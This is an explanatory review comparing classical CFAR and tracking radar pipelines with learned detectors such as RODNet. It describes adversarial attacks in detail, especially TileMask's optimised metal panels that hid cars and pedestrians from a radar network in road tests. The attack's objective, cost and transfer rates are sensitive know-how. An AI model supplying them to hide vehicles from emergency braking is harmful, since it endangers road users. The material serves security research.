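# Robustness of learned radar perception compared with classical CFAR and tracking pipelines

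## How radar echoes become detected and tracked objects

Automotive radar measures the distance, speed and direction of objects around a car by sending out radio waves and analysing the echoes. Automatic emergency braking, blind-spot warning and lane-change assistance use radar largely because it works in fog and in the dark. These conditions can impair cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or both.

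A radar antenna receives the sum of reflections from cars, kerbs, railings and bridges, plus noise. Before a braking system can use this signal, software has to identify which parts of it come from something the car could hit. Engineers have long built that software by hand as a chain of Fourier transforms, an adaptive threshold, a clustering rule and a tracking filter, which is called the classical pipeline. In a learned pipeline, a trained neural network decides what is an object, working from radar maps or from the raw samples. Both pipelines start from the same signal, so this section describes it first.

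### From chirp to map

Most car radars are FMCW radars (frequency-modulated continuous wave). Such a radar sends out a chirp, a burst whose frequency climbs steadily at a slope S. The chirp travels to an object at distance d, bounces back, and arrives after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. The outgoing frequency has kept climbing in the meantime, so the echo always lies below the outgoing signal by the same number of hertz. The receiver mixes the two signals and keeps the difference, the beat frequency:

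f = 2Sd/c

If a chirp rises by 20 MHz per microsecond, the echo from a car 50 m ahead returns after a third of a microsecond. The outgoing signal has climbed by about 6.7 MHz in that time, and this difference is the beat frequency. A car at 100 m would give twice that. A road scene produces many beat frequencies, and a Fourier transform separates them into bins, one per step of distance. The width of a step is c/2B, where B is the bandwidth that the chirp sweeps, so 1 GHz gives steps of 15 cm. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on these radars, notes that receivers filter out beat frequencies above 10 to 20 MHz, and that one Texas Instruments radar stops at 15 MHz. At the slope in this example, that radar would detect nothing beyond about 112 m.

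Speed comes from comparing chirps. A radar typically sends 256 of them per frame, and if the object moves between one chirp and the next, the phase of the echo shifts by

Δφ = 4πvT/λ

where v is the speed towards or away from the radar, T the time from one chirp to the next, and λ the wavelength, about 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. A car closing at 10 m/s moves half a millimetre in 50 microseconds. The round trip shortens by a full millimetre, roughly a quarter of a wave, and the phase turns by some 92 degrees. A second Fourier transform, run across the chirps, converts this steady turning into a speed. Phase repeats after a full circle, so the method can only tell speeds apart up to λ/4T in either direction, here 19.5 m/s. Faster objects show up at a wrong speed unless the designer spaces the chirps more tightly or resolves the ambiguity afterwards. The output of the two transforms is the range-Doppler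 map, a grid of echo strength by distance and radial speed.

A radar needs a row of antennas to measure direction. An echo from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, and a further Fourier transform along the row turns the resulting phase differences into a horizontal angle. The range-azimuth map shows echo strength by distance and horizontal angle. More antennas give finer angular resolution, and designers get them cheaply by adding transmitters, since each pairing of a transmitter with a receiver acts as a separate "virtual" antenna. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector Using the RaDelft Dataset* (Roldan, Palffy and colleagues, 2024) uses data recorded while driving through Delft with a radar of 12 transmitters and 16 receivers, which can in theory separate two objects 1.33 degrees apart straight ahead. The radar also measures elevation, but poorly, because few of its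 virtual antennas lie one above another. Engineers call a sensor that reports distance, speed and both angles a 4D radar, and they call the full grid of echo strength over those dimensions the radar cube.

### The classical pipeline

Objects appear as bright cells in these maps, but a single fixed threshold fails to pick them out because the background varies so much. Energy from a strong reflector leaks into neighbouring angles, and according to Roldan and colleagues, the leakage from a nearby object may be 20 dB (a factor of 100) stronger than the echo of a distant pedestrian. A threshold low enough to detect the pedestrian would also produce false detections around every parked van.

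CFAR, short for constant false alarm rate, computes a separate threshold for each cell from the cells around it. In the cell-averaging version, CA-CFAR, the detector averages the power in N reference cells near the cell under test and multiplies that average by a factor α:

threshold = α × (mean of the N reference cells), with α = N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1)

Pfa is the probability, chosen by the designer, that noise alone triggers a detection. The expression for α above assumes that the noise power in each cell has an exponential distribution, as it usually does for random receiver noise. The chance that a noise cell exceeds α times the mean of N others is then (1 + α/N)^(−N), and setting this equal to Pfa and solving for α gives the expression. With 16 reference cells and a Pfa of one in ten thousand, α is about 12.5. With an unlimited number of reference cells it would be 9.2; the higher value compensates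 for estimating the noise level from a small sample. Even at this setting, a map of 256 by 256 cells yields six or seven false detections per frame from noise alone, which the later steps have to remove.

The average excludes the cells immediately next to the cell under test, called guard cells, because an object's own energy spills into them and would raise the threshold for detecting it. Choosing the number of guard cells means guessing how large the object will be, and an object that extends beyond them still raises its own threshold. *See Further Than CFAR* (Roldan, Palffy and colleagues, 2024) used 10 guard cells in range and 16 in Doppler and azimuth for its averaging detectors. No single choice suits a road, because a nearby truck fills many cells in angle, the same truck far away may fill one, and a pedestrian is small at any distance.

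Averaging also lets a strong echo in the reference cells hide a weaker object nearby, an effect radar engineers call masking. If the noise has a mean power of 1, the threshold is about 12.5, and the detector reports a motorcycle with an echo of 50. If a truck with an echo of 100 occupies one of the 16 reference cells, the mean rises to about 7.2 and the threshold to about 90, so the detector misses the motorcycle. Hunt and colleagues report more generally that the detection probability of CA-CFAR drops sharply in unusually strong clutter or when two objects are close together. An attacker can create these conditions deliberately.

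Ordered-statistic CFAR, or OS-CFAR, replaces the average by a rank. The detector sorts the N reference cells by power, takes the k-th smallest value, and multiplies that by its own factor α, which satisfies

Pfa = ∏ (N − i)/(N − i + α), for i from 0 to k − 1

A common choice for k is three quarters of N. With 16 cells, that is the twelfth value, which the truck hardly affects because it ranks sixteenth. This protection fails once strong echoes occupy more than four of the 16 cells. Sorting also takes more computation than averaging.

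Every cell that passes the threshold becomes a point with a position, a radial speed and a strength. To save computation, many embedded systems run CFAR on the range-Doppler map and calculate angles only for the cells that pass. The resulting point cloud still contains several points for some objects and stray points that belong to none. DBSCAN, a density-based clustering rule, groups nearby points and removes isolated ones. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points, counting itself, lie within its radius. Core points within that radius of one another form a cluster, which also includes any other points within the radius of a core point. The remaining points are discarded as noise. The number of objects doesn't have to be known in advance, but each object must produce enough points. With a minimum of three,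 a pedestrian who returns only two points is discarded. Lowering the minimum to two can keep the pedestrian, but it also allows two noise detections that happen to be close together to count as an object.

The tracker links clusters from frame to frame. For each object a Kalman tracker stores a state x, typically position and velocity, and a covariance matrix P that expresses the uncertainty of that state. When a new frame arrives, it first predicts:

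x⁻ = Fx, P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

The matrix F moves the position forward by velocity times elapsed time, and Q adds uncertainty for whatever the motion model leaves out, such as braking or steering. Next comes the gate. The tracker takes the difference between a measurement z and the prediction, ν = z − Hx⁻, where H picks out the quantities that the radar measures. It then computes the expected spread of that difference, C = HP⁻Hᵀ + R, where R is the measurement noise, and admits the measurement only if

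νᵀC⁻¹ν ≤ γ

With two measured coordinates, γ = 9.21 admits 99% of genuine measurements, provided the assumed noise is right. Finally the tracker corrects the prediction by a weighted share of the difference:

x = x⁻ + Kν, P = (I − KH)P⁻, with K = P⁻HᵀC⁻¹

Suppose a tracked car is 50 m away and closing at 10 m/s, and the radar delivers ten frames a second. The tracker predicts a distance of 49 m for the next frame. If the standard error is 0.4 m for the prediction and 0.3 m for the measurement, the combined standard error is 0.5 m. A gate of three standard errors on either side of the prediction then runs from 47.5 to 50.5 m. A detection at 49.5 m falls inside the gate, and with a weight K of 0.64, the corrected position is 49.32 m. A detection at 53 m falls outside and can only start a new track.

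New tracks are tentative at first. A typical rule confirms a track once three of the last five frames have contained a matching detection, and deletes it after about three misses in a row. Isolated noise rarely lasts long enough to be confirmed. The gate only checks whether a measurement lies where the motion model allows, so a forged target that moves believably could pass it.

### A learned pipeline: RODNet

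The network in *RODNet* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) runs without CFAR, clustering or a Kalman tracker. Its radar had only 2 transmitters and 4 receivers, with an angular resolution of about 15 degrees, which corresponds to a width of more than 6 m at a range of 25 m. A person would struggle to tell a cyclist from a lamp post in one of its range-azimuth maps.

RODNet takes a short sequence of range-azimuth maps from successive frames as input. Each cell holds a complex number because the radar measures both strength and phase. The network receives the real and imaginary parts as two channels, much as an image network receives red, green and blue. Each frame can contribute maps from several chirps, which a small module called M-Net merges by convolving across the chirps and keeping the strongest responses. M-Net does roughly the same job as the Doppler transform, but with weights learned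 in training.

The merged maps then pass through the main network, an hourglass-shaped stack of three-dimensional convolutions over range, azimuth and time. It compresses the sequence to a coarse summary and expands it again, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail. Wang and colleagues include time because a pedestrian's swinging limbs move at many speeds while a car's body moves as one, and a single frame shows little of this. A moving object changes its place in the map during the sequence, so an ordinary filter would read the wrong cells. RODNet therefore uses temporal deformable convolution, in which the network learns offsets that shift the cells each filter reads.

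Out come three confidence maps for each frame, one each for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, in the same range-azimuth coordinates. The value in a cell is the estimated probability that an object of that class is there. A hand-written rule turns the maps into a list. It collects all local peaks, accepts the highest, deletes other peaks that are too similar to it, and repeats until none are left. The similarity of two peaks is

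exp(−d² / 2(sκ)²)

where d is the distance between them, s the distance from the radar, and κ a tolerance that depends on the class. Each surviving peak gives a class, a location and a confidence.

RODNet needs labelled examples for training, but hardly anybody can label a radar map by eye. Wang and colleagues therefore used a camera for most of the labelling. An image network finds and classifies the road users in the video, and software projects their estimated positions into radar coordinates, though distances estimated from the camera are imprecise. A CFAR detector supplies peaks with accurate distances, but these have no class and many are false. Multiplying the two probability maps keeps the detections that both sensors support, so CFAR contributes to RODNet's training labels. The recordings, a dataset named CRUW, cover 3.5 hours and about 400,000 frames of car parks, campus roads,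 city streets and a little motorway. RODNet learned from them which reflection patterns (distributions of echo strength over the parts of an object) indicate a car.

Learned detectors commonly follow the pattern that *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao et al., 2023) describes. A network takes several consecutive range-azimuth maps and outputs candidates, each with a location and a confidence for each class. A final step then discards weak candidates and merges the rest. Some networks take range-Doppler maps or the full radar cube instead. Other detectors run a network after CFAR, so they belong to the mixed pipelines.

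### What designers gain over CFAR

CFAR discards much of the radar data. Wang and colleagues report that it leaves fewer than five points on a nearby car, and it does not assign a class to any of them. Five years later, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *RADE-Net* and add that the loss is greatest for pedestrians and cyclists. According to the review *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), radar point clouds remain sparser than those of lidar, and current research tries to clean them up and fill them in. Reading the data before the threshold avoids the loss, and *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly do so, but the data are large. A full cube in the recordings that Leitgeb and colleagues used takes 260 MB per frame, and their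 method begins by shrinking it to 21 MB.

On CRUW, RODNet reached an average precision of 86.0 and an average recall of 87.9, both out of 100. Average precision penalises both missed objects and false ones, while average recall reflects only how many real objects the detector finds. The best competitor, CFAR followed by an image-style classification network, scored 40.7 and 72.9. The gap depends heavily on the scene. In easy scenes, average precision was 97.0 for RODNet and 85.2 for the competitor, and in hard scenes it was 67.3 and 11.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the false positives that CFAR produces in cluttered surroundings. That is plausible, but clustering and tracking are meant to remove false positives, and the competitor was CFAR with a classifier, not the full classical chain.

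The Delft detector attacks a narrower problem. It takes three consecutive radar cubes and marks which cells of a three-dimensional grid contain something, without naming it. Lidar provides the answers for training, which spares Roldan and colleagues any manual labelling. They recorded 16,975 frames in seven scenes and kept two scenes for the test. Detection probability is the share of lidar-occupied cells that the detector also marks, and false-alarm probability the share of empty cells that it marks wrongly. The Chamfer distance adds up two averages: from each lidar point to the nearest radar point, and from each radar point to the nearest lidar point. Lower is better. *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* gives these results against the best CFAR variant that the group tried:

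| Test | Detector | Detection probability | False-alarm probability | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With elevation | Network | 62.13% | 2.77% | 1.54 m |
| With elevation | OS-CFAR | 0.41% | 0.015% | 6.73 m |
| Without elevation | Network | 74.83% | 1.12% | 2.92 m |
| Without elevation | OS-CFAR | 11.56% | 3.1% | 4.11 m |

A detection probability of 0.41% understates how well CFAR detects objects, because the measure counts cells, and lidar covers the whole visible side of a car where CFAR leaves a handful of points. If radar and lidar disagree by a few centimetres, CFAR also gets no credit for a detection because it marks a different cell, whereas the network has learned the offset from the same lidar used to grade it. Roldan and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the Chamfer distance a better guide. By that measure, the network cuts the error by 77% with elevation and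 by 29% without it. The smaller figure is probably fairer, because this radar measures elevation poorly. *See Further Than CFAR*, the group's earlier paper, shows the same pattern with a single-frame network, which detected 65.32% of cells, against 1.72% for the most sensitive of the five CFAR variants reported.

The false-alarm figure also needs care in a discussion of attacks, because it counts a car drawn a few cells too wide the same as a ghost car on an empty road. A good score in this table is therefore weak evidence of how the network handles false echoes.

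Muckelroy, Alsakabi and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of 2D Segmentation Backbones on Point Cloud Predictions*, improved on the Delft network by replacing its central component with a larger one, which reduced the Chamfer distance from 1.54 to 1.175 m on the same recordings. The modified network had a detection rate of 64.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. An even larger component increased the distance to 2.23 m, apparently because it learned noise. The threshold may not be the only cause of lost accuracy. Alsharif, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds*, found that a network using CFAR points can match one using the dense range-Doppler map, and can outperform it when each point includes extra information from the surrounding spectrum.

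### The vocabulary of attacks

All of these tests use genuine echoes. Spoofing means sending or returning a radar signal that imitates an echo. A ghost attack makes the radar report an object that isn't there, and a hiding attack makes it miss a real one. Hunt and colleagues call these false-positive and false-negative attacks, and add a translation attack, which hides a real object and shows a ghost of it somewhere else.

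An attacker can also mislead a radar without transmitting anything, by changing the objects that reflect its signal. Research on neural networks has shown that a small, carefully chosen change to an input can completely alter the output. The attacker looks for an input X′, close to the original input X, for which the model's output M(X′) is wrong. An adversarial object is a physical version of this attack, with a shape optimised so that its echo misleads a particular model.

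The terms white-box and black-box have two meanings in this field. For Hunt and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the radar's settings, such as chirp slope and frame timing, and a black-box attacker has to estimate them by listening. An error of just 20 nanoseconds in the estimated start of a frame puts the false echo 3 m from its intended position. In work on neural networks, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and a black-box attacker does not. An attacker may well know the radar but not the model, or the reverse, so each use of these terms needs to specify which meaning applies.

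Attack success rate is the share of radar frames in which the attack achieves its goal, unless a study defines it otherwise. An adaptive attacker tailors the attack to the detector or defence in use. Adaptive attacks are therefore a harder test of a defence than attacks designed without knowledge of it.

One view in the disagreement about learned radar is that neural networks create a new way to attack the sensor, because an optimiser can search for small changes in the echo that make a network fail. An attacker could then hide a car by putting a few suitably shaped reflectors on it, and would not need a transmitter or nanosecond timing.

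The opposing view is that networks make radar harder to deceive, because CFAR accepts any echo that is strong enough, while a network trained on real traffic also uses the reflection pattern and rejects echoes that no real car would produce. Zhu and colleagues, who present their own attack on networks, report that earlier spoofing methods changed the radar measurements but did not effectively fool the networks that processed them.

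## The view that neural networks add a new way to attack radar

CFAR only compares the power in one cell with the power around it, so hiding a car from it takes a large change in the echo or its surroundings, unless the echo is already close to the threshold. In the earlier example, the detector compared an echo of 50 with a threshold of 12.5, based on 16 reference cells with a mean power of 1. An attacker can get that echo rejected by removing three quarters of it, or by raising the mean of the reference cells to 4, which takes 48 extra units of power, almost as much as the echo contains. A car often fills several cells, and the attacker has to do this for each of them.

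A neural network combines thousands of radar cells using weights learned in training. The case against learned radar is that an attacker can exploit these weights, which a threshold rule does not have.

### The gradient argument

Engineers train a network by giving it a labelled radar map, measuring the error in its output, and computing how a small change in each weight would alter that error. This calculation, called backpropagation, runs backwards through the layers. Continuing it to the input gives the gradient, a list of derivatives with one for each cell of the map. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore work out whether a slightly stronger echo in a given cell would raise or lower the network's confidence that a car is present, and by how much.

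Let M(X) be the confidence for a map X. For a small change Δ,

M(X + Δ) ≈ M(X) + Σ gᵢΔᵢ

where gᵢ is the derivative for cell i. If the attacker may change no cell by more than ε, the best choice is Δᵢ = −ε·sign(gᵢ), which lowers the confidence by ε Σ|gᵢ|. Suppose that the map has 128 by 128 cells and that all the derivatives have the same size g. Each cell then contributes εg, and the total drop is 16,384 εg. Random noise of the same strength raises the confidence in about half the cells and lowers it in the other half. Its typical net effect is only the square root of the number of cells, 128 εg. Knowing the gradient makes the same amount of interference 128 times as effective.

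Real gradients are much less even than this, and the approximation is inaccurate for larger changes, so the figure of 128 is only an illustration. It still shows how a network that tolerates plenty of ordinary noise can fail on much weaker noise designed by an attacker. The attacker doesn't have to jam the radar or mask the car's echo with a stronger one, either of which would leave obvious traces in the map.

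### An early test on recorded echoes

In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, Guesmi and Alouani (2022) applied this method to an ultra-wideband radar, a short-range type that sends very brief pulses instead of chirps. The shape of the returning pulse depends on the obstacle's material, form and size. A small network with about 90,000 weights, trained on 800 recorded echoes to distinguish cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams, classified 99.31% of the test echoes correctly.

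In this white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and tries to make it assign the wrong class to an echo. Changing each sample of the echo by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign caused errors in 64% of cases at ε = 0.001, 93% at 0.002 and 98% at 0.005. A method that takes many smaller steps, and usually gives stronger attacks, did slightly worse at the same settings, with 50%, 87% and 96%.

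Both methods compute new noise for each echo, so an attacker on the street would have to know the echo before it reached the radar. Guesmi and Alouani therefore also computed universal noise, a single pattern meant to work on any echo. At ε = 0.01, tailored noise caused errors in 98% of cases, while universal noise caused them in 57% or 69%, depending on the method. With stronger noise, the method that gave 69% reached 89% at ε = 0.02, while the other needed ε = 0.05 to exceed 90%.

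All these rates depend on the noise arriving exactly in step with the echo. When Guesmi and Alouani added random delays, the attacks succeeded far less often, and the weakest noise had no effect. The attack uses the gradient to choose a noise value for each sample, so a delay adds every value to the wrong sample. They then designed noise that works on average over many random delays, and limited it to the radar's frequency range so that a filter would not remove it. Training on attacked echoes weakened this attack too, though in their view not enough.

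### How TileMask works

A reflector avoids the timing problem because it sends back the radar's own signal. Zhu and colleagues used this in TileMask, their 2023 hiding attack on RODNet. The adversarial objects are panels covered with small metal tiles, each tilted at its own angle. Radio waves at these frequencies barely penetrate metal, so wherever a panel covers the car, the echo of the tiles replaces the echo of the bodywork. A tile reflects most strongly in one direction and less strongly to either side. The amplitude that returns to the radar is approximately

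Aᵣ = kAᵢ exp(−θ²/2σ²)

where Aᵢ is the amplitude of the incoming wave and θ the angle between the direction of strongest reflection and the direction of the radar. The constant k depends on the material and area of the tile, and σ describes how widely it scatters the wave. A tile with θ = 0 returns its maximum. At θ = 2σ it returns about 14% of that. By choosing the tilts, the attacker sets the echo strength spot by spot and so changes the car's reflection pattern. Absorbing materials, which some military aircraft use, cannot easily do this, because each material reflects a fixed share of the signal.

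Before optimising anything, Zhu and colleagues tested panels with two tile patterns at each of four places on a car 6 m from the radar. All eight arrangements changed the values in the radar map, each in a different way, and also changed the features that RODNet computed from it. They then had to find an arrangement that made the network fail to detect the car.

The attacker looks for the number, sizes, positions and tilts of the tiled panels that minimise

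M(X′) + w₁A + w₂T

Here X′ is the range-azimuth map of the car with the panels attached, and M(X′) is RODNet's confidence that a car is there. The panels have total area A and average tilt T. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much confidence the attacker will accept in exchange for panels that are small, flat and easy to disguise.

Evaluating this expression requires simulating the radar echo. Zhu and colleagues divided a three-dimensional model of the car into small triangles and summed the echoes from each. For the surroundings, they used point clouds from lidar recordings and treated every point as a small reflecting surface. The simulated maps of various targets had an average structural similarity of more than 90% to measured maps. The tilt of a tile determines the amplitude of its echo, the echoes add up to the received signal, Fourier transforms convert the signal into a map, and RODNet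 converts the map into a confidence. Because each step has a derivative, the attacker can work backward from the confidence to compute how a small change in one tile's tilt would affect it.

This works for the tilts but not for the number of panels, which is a whole number and has no derivative. Zhu and colleagues decide where to place panels with an importance score, which measures how much the detection depends on each small surface. It combines two effects. The first is what happens when the echo sᵢ of a surface disappears:

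W₋ = F(sᵢ) × (average gradient as all the echoes grow from zero to their actual strength)

F stands for the Fourier transforms, and the gradient is that of the confidence with respect to the map. The second effect is what happens when the surface reflects as much as physically possible, with an echo smax:

W₊ = (F(smax) − F(sᵢ)) × (average gradient as the echoes grow from their actual strength to the maximum)

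The importance of the surface is the absolute value of W₋ + W₊. If the sum is positive, a stronger echo from this surface raises the detection confidence, and if it is negative, a stronger echo lowers it. The averages are needed because a gradient at a single point can be misleading. When a network detects a car with near-certainty, weakening one echo slightly may barely change the confidence, but removing that echo entirely may make the network miss the car.

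The procedure starts with panels on the highest-scoring areas. It then alternates between adjusting the tilts and removing tiles that contribute little, until neither step brings a worthwhile gain. To make the panels work outside the simulation, Zhu and colleagues minimised the sum of the expression over many simulated distances, orientations, speeds and backgrounds, with small random errors in panel placement.

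The scores also help explain why small panels are enough. On the rear of the test car, the important surfaces clustered in a few places, mostly near the spots with the strongest echoes. According to Zhu and colleagues, strong echoes dominate the sum that the network receives in training, so the network comes to rely on them. A few well-placed panels can therefore cover most of the surfaces that detection depends on.

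### The road tests

The optimisation produced two panels with a total area of 0.06 square metres, about one sheet of A4 paper. Zhu and colleagues disguised them as a pizza advertisement on the back of a black saloon, then drove a radar-equipped car towards the saloon from 20 m to 2 m. They repeated the approach ten times in each of four places, none of which was used in the design. RODNet detected the saloon in 95% of 2,243 frames without the panels and in 7% of 2,316 frames with them. The attack success rate was between 91% and 96% in all four places, and 92% in 200 simulated street scenes.

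The attack hid the car in 80% of frames at distances of 2 to 8 m and in all frames from 8 to 20 m. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h, so a first detection at 8 m comes too late to prevent a collision at that speed. A tracker that waits for confirmation over several frames may also discard the few close-range detections as false alarms. The tests stopped at 20 m, but a car on a motorway has to detect obstacles much further away.

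These results depend on how the metal on the car is designed and placed. Two plain metal boards with twice the area, attached at random places and angles, had a success rate of 7%. This was almost no effect, since RODNet missed the car in about 5% of frames anyway. When Zhu and colleagues optimised the size, position and angle of such boards, the rate rose to 30%. A general-purpose search over tiled panels, without the alternating procedure, reached 43% with more than twice the area of the final design. The comparison also included an injected spoofing signal, which reached 15%, a result that supports the case for networks.

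The method also works on other cars and on pedestrians. RODNet detected a pedestrian in 89% of frames, but in only 5% when the pedestrian carried 0.04 square metres of panels in a backpack. In simulation, panels designed for other saloons, an SUV and other pedestrians hid them in 89% to 94% of frames. The attacker doesn't need an exact model of the car. On the road, the panels designed for the black saloon also hid a different saloon in 88% of 1,186 frames. In simulation, they hid two more saloons in 85% and 89% of frames, but an SUV in only 38%. Panels designed for the SUV, with twice the area, hid it in 93%. An attacker therefore needs to know the vehicle's rough shape, which is easy to find out. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of a panel at about $10. Panels placed 7 cm away from their intended positions still hid the car in about 80% of frames.

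For these tests, Zhu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about the victim's detector, including the network and the radar settings. They defend this assumption by noting that some companies publish their driving software and that an attacker could buy the same car and take it apart. They also tested attacks in which the attacker knows the radar but has the wrong network. The table gives success rates for three other networks that read range-azimuth maps, using panels designed for each network and panels designed for RODNet.

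| Network under attack | Panels designed for this network | Area of those panels | Panels designed for RODNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RODNet-hgwi | 87% | 0.14 m² | 65% |
| RODCSN | 85% | 0.11 m² | 50% |
| SENet | 95% | 0.15 m² | 72% |

The last column shows that the attack is black-box with respect to the model. A threshold designer might find this more worrying than the 93% measured on the road, because it suggests that different networks depend on the same parts of a car. But the networks in the table are similar. RODNet-hgwi is a variant of RODNet, and all of them do the same task on the same kind of map. The panels may transfer less well to a manufacturer's own network, which would be trained on other recordings for another radar and may have less in common with RODNet.

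### Attacks on point clouds and raw samples

Many radar networks receive a point cloud rather than a dense map. Alsharif and colleagues note that car radars typically compute much of the point cloud on dedicated accelerators, so the network's developers have little control over what information survives. In such a mixed pipeline, CFAR might remove the small changes that gradient attacks depend on.

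Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, give a reason to doubt this. They built R-PointNet, a network that classifies objects from radar points collected over a few frames, and then an attack on it called R-C&W. The name refers to a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which looks for the smallest change δ that still produces a wrong answer. It minimises

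D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ)

where D measures the size of the change, f falls as the network moves towards the wrong class, and c sets the balance between the two. On point clouds from recorded radar measurements, Hadad and colleagues found that changes too small to distinguish from the original data could degrade the classification dramatically.

That makes the network a weak point even when a threshold filters its input, but the attack is not yet practical on a road. Someone beside a street cannot edit the point cloud directly and would have to produce echoes that CFAR turns into exactly the desired points. The consequence also differs from that of TileMask. A misclassified car still appears as a cluster of points, so a braking system that reacts to any solid object could stop for it.

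Other networks work on the raw samples, before any Fourier transform. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attacked networks of this kind in military radars, where their job is to recognise what type of jamming the radar is receiving. The jammer adds a small change to its own signal so that the network misidentifies it. The attack is black-box with respect to the model. The jammer computes the change on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers:

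maximise the average of L(f(T(x + δ)), y), with no sample of δ larger than ε

L is the error of the substitute network f, and y is the correct label. T is a random distortion like those a real radio channel would add, such as a delay, a phase rotation or noise. Averaging over many distortions deals with the synchronisation problem that made the simplest attacks of 2022 fail. The method also cuts the signal into segments and optimises each separately, so that the change depends less on how the substitute network combines distant parts of the signal.

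Xing and colleagues tested nine networks of different designs, each against changes computed on the other eight, and the average success rate was 10.36% above that of the best earlier method. They also simulated the radar's receiver, which bears more directly on the comparison with CFAR. The false target's peak kept its full height, and the background noise rose so little that it stayed within CFAR's tolerance. The threshold stage would therefore respond almost as it does to the unaltered signal, while the network behind it could assign the wrong label. This is a clear example of the gradient argument, but they demonstrated it only in simulation and for jamming recognition, which is a different task from finding cars.

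Detectors that read the full radar cube, or projections of it, do not seem to have been tested against a comparable attack. RADE-Net, a recent detector by Leitgeb and colleagues, combines distance, horizontal angle, speed and elevation, and performs 6.5% better than other current radar-only models on a large dataset. A tiled panel moves with the car and leaves its speed unchanged, so the extra dimensions might make the attack harder. They might also make it easier by giving the attacker more inputs to distort, but both ideas are untested guesses.

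One recent result is evidence against this view. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, altered the radar point clouds of five systems that combine radar with a camera. Three kinds of radar perturbation impaired object detection only slightly, while blurring or distorting the camera image impaired it severely. Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of the radar perturbations partly to how these systems filter and weight radar points, and partly to their heavy dependence on the camera. The second explanation does not suggest that radar networks are robust, since a system that makes little use of its radar is little affected when the radar is wrong. The perturbations were also black-box and did not use the model's gradients, so they do not test the strongest part of the argument.

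### Does the weakness come from learning?

Classical processing also has gradients that an attacker can exploit, although the gradient argument often comes with the claim that it has none. In CA-CFAR, the margin by which a cell passes the threshold rises by one unit for each unit of power in the cell and falls by α/N for each unit in a reference cell. An attacker can calculate these derivatives from the formula without a copy of the detector.

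In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) tested the same observation experimentally on scanners that use radar to form an image of a nearby object, as in airport screening. Classical algorithms compute the image by multiplying the measurements by a fixed matrix, which is as easy to differentiate as any network. The attacker transmits a signal alongside the genuine echoes and uses gradient descent to adjust its strength and phase at each scanning position until the computed image resembles a chosen false one. The optimisation also includes a term that limits the signal's power. The attack assumes white-box knowledge of both the scanner and the algorithm.

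Dorje and colleagues tested five classical and five learned algorithms, and the attack worked with moderate power. The learned algorithms were more robust than the classical ones, a result they call surprising. The experiment combined measured signals in simulation, and the algorithms produced images, which is a different task from deciding whether a car is there. The attack also used a transmitter, whereas TileMask needs none. Even so, the result rules out the simple argument that networks are attackable because they have gradients and hand-designed processing is safe because it has none. The remaining claim is that a small, well-chosen change in the echo may completely change a network's output, while a threshold's output changes only when the power does.

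A designer can try to train this sensitivity away, and Zhu and colleagues did. They added simulated cars to the training data and randomly varied the echoes from the 30% of surfaces with the highest importance scores, so that the network had to learn from the others as well. They also changed the quantity that training minimises to

L + γ|W_I − W_U|

where L is the ordinary error, W_I the average importance of the important surfaces, W_U that of the unimportant ones, and γ a weight of 0.01. The added term penalises a network that relies on a few spots. In simulation, the success rate against RODNet fell from 92% to 34%. For the three other networks it was between 30% and 46% after the same treatment.

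Zhu and colleagues do not make clear whether they computed new panels to attack the retrained network or reused the old ones. If the panels were new, 34% is the success rate of an attacker who adapts to the defence, and the defence removes most of the problem. If they were old, the figure only measures how well panels designed for one network work against another. Part of the drop could then come from the change of network, since panels designed for RODNet hid the car from RODCSN in only 50% of frames without any defence. An attacker who computed new panels for the retrained network might recover much of the lost success. Zhu and colleagues also do not report how reliably the retrained network detects cars when no panels are present, and the defence would not be worthwhile if it caused the network to miss many of them.

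It is still unclear whether TileMask exploits a flaw in the network or just weakens the echo. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of attack in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, a study of Wi-Fi sensing. An adversarial example keeps the measurement close to that of the real scene and exploits a weakness in the software that interprets it. Their own attack reproduces the measurement that a different scene would have caused, which would deceive even a perfect interpreter. Only the adversarial example counts against neural networks in particular.

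TileMask is hard to place on either side of that line, because its panels may work partly by weakening the car's whole echo, and a sufficiently weak echo would fail a threshold too. Its optimisation penalises the area and tilt of the panels but not the change in the radar map, so it does not ensure that the car's echo stays strong. The panels also cover places close to the strongest echoes. With an angular resolution of about 15 degrees, the rear of a car fits into a single angular cell from roughly 7 m outwards, so the map cannot show the echo strength on the left and right sides of the car separately. The attack begins to succeed in every frame at about that distance.

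Passive objects can also defeat classical processing. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes attacks on car radar that use reflecting or absorbing objects. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier design whose absorbing tags hide an object from the raw radar measurement, although its material works only between 18 and 40 GHz, well below the 77 GHz of current car radars. The failure of the plain boards suggests that the panels exploit a weakness specific to neural networks, since it shows that the pattern of the tiles matters and not just the amount of metal. Testing the same panels against a CFAR pipeline would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Zhu and colleagues tested them only against neural networks. Their road test shows that an attacker can hide a car from RODNet with a sheet of paper's worth of metal, but not whether a CFAR threshold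 would still have detected the car.

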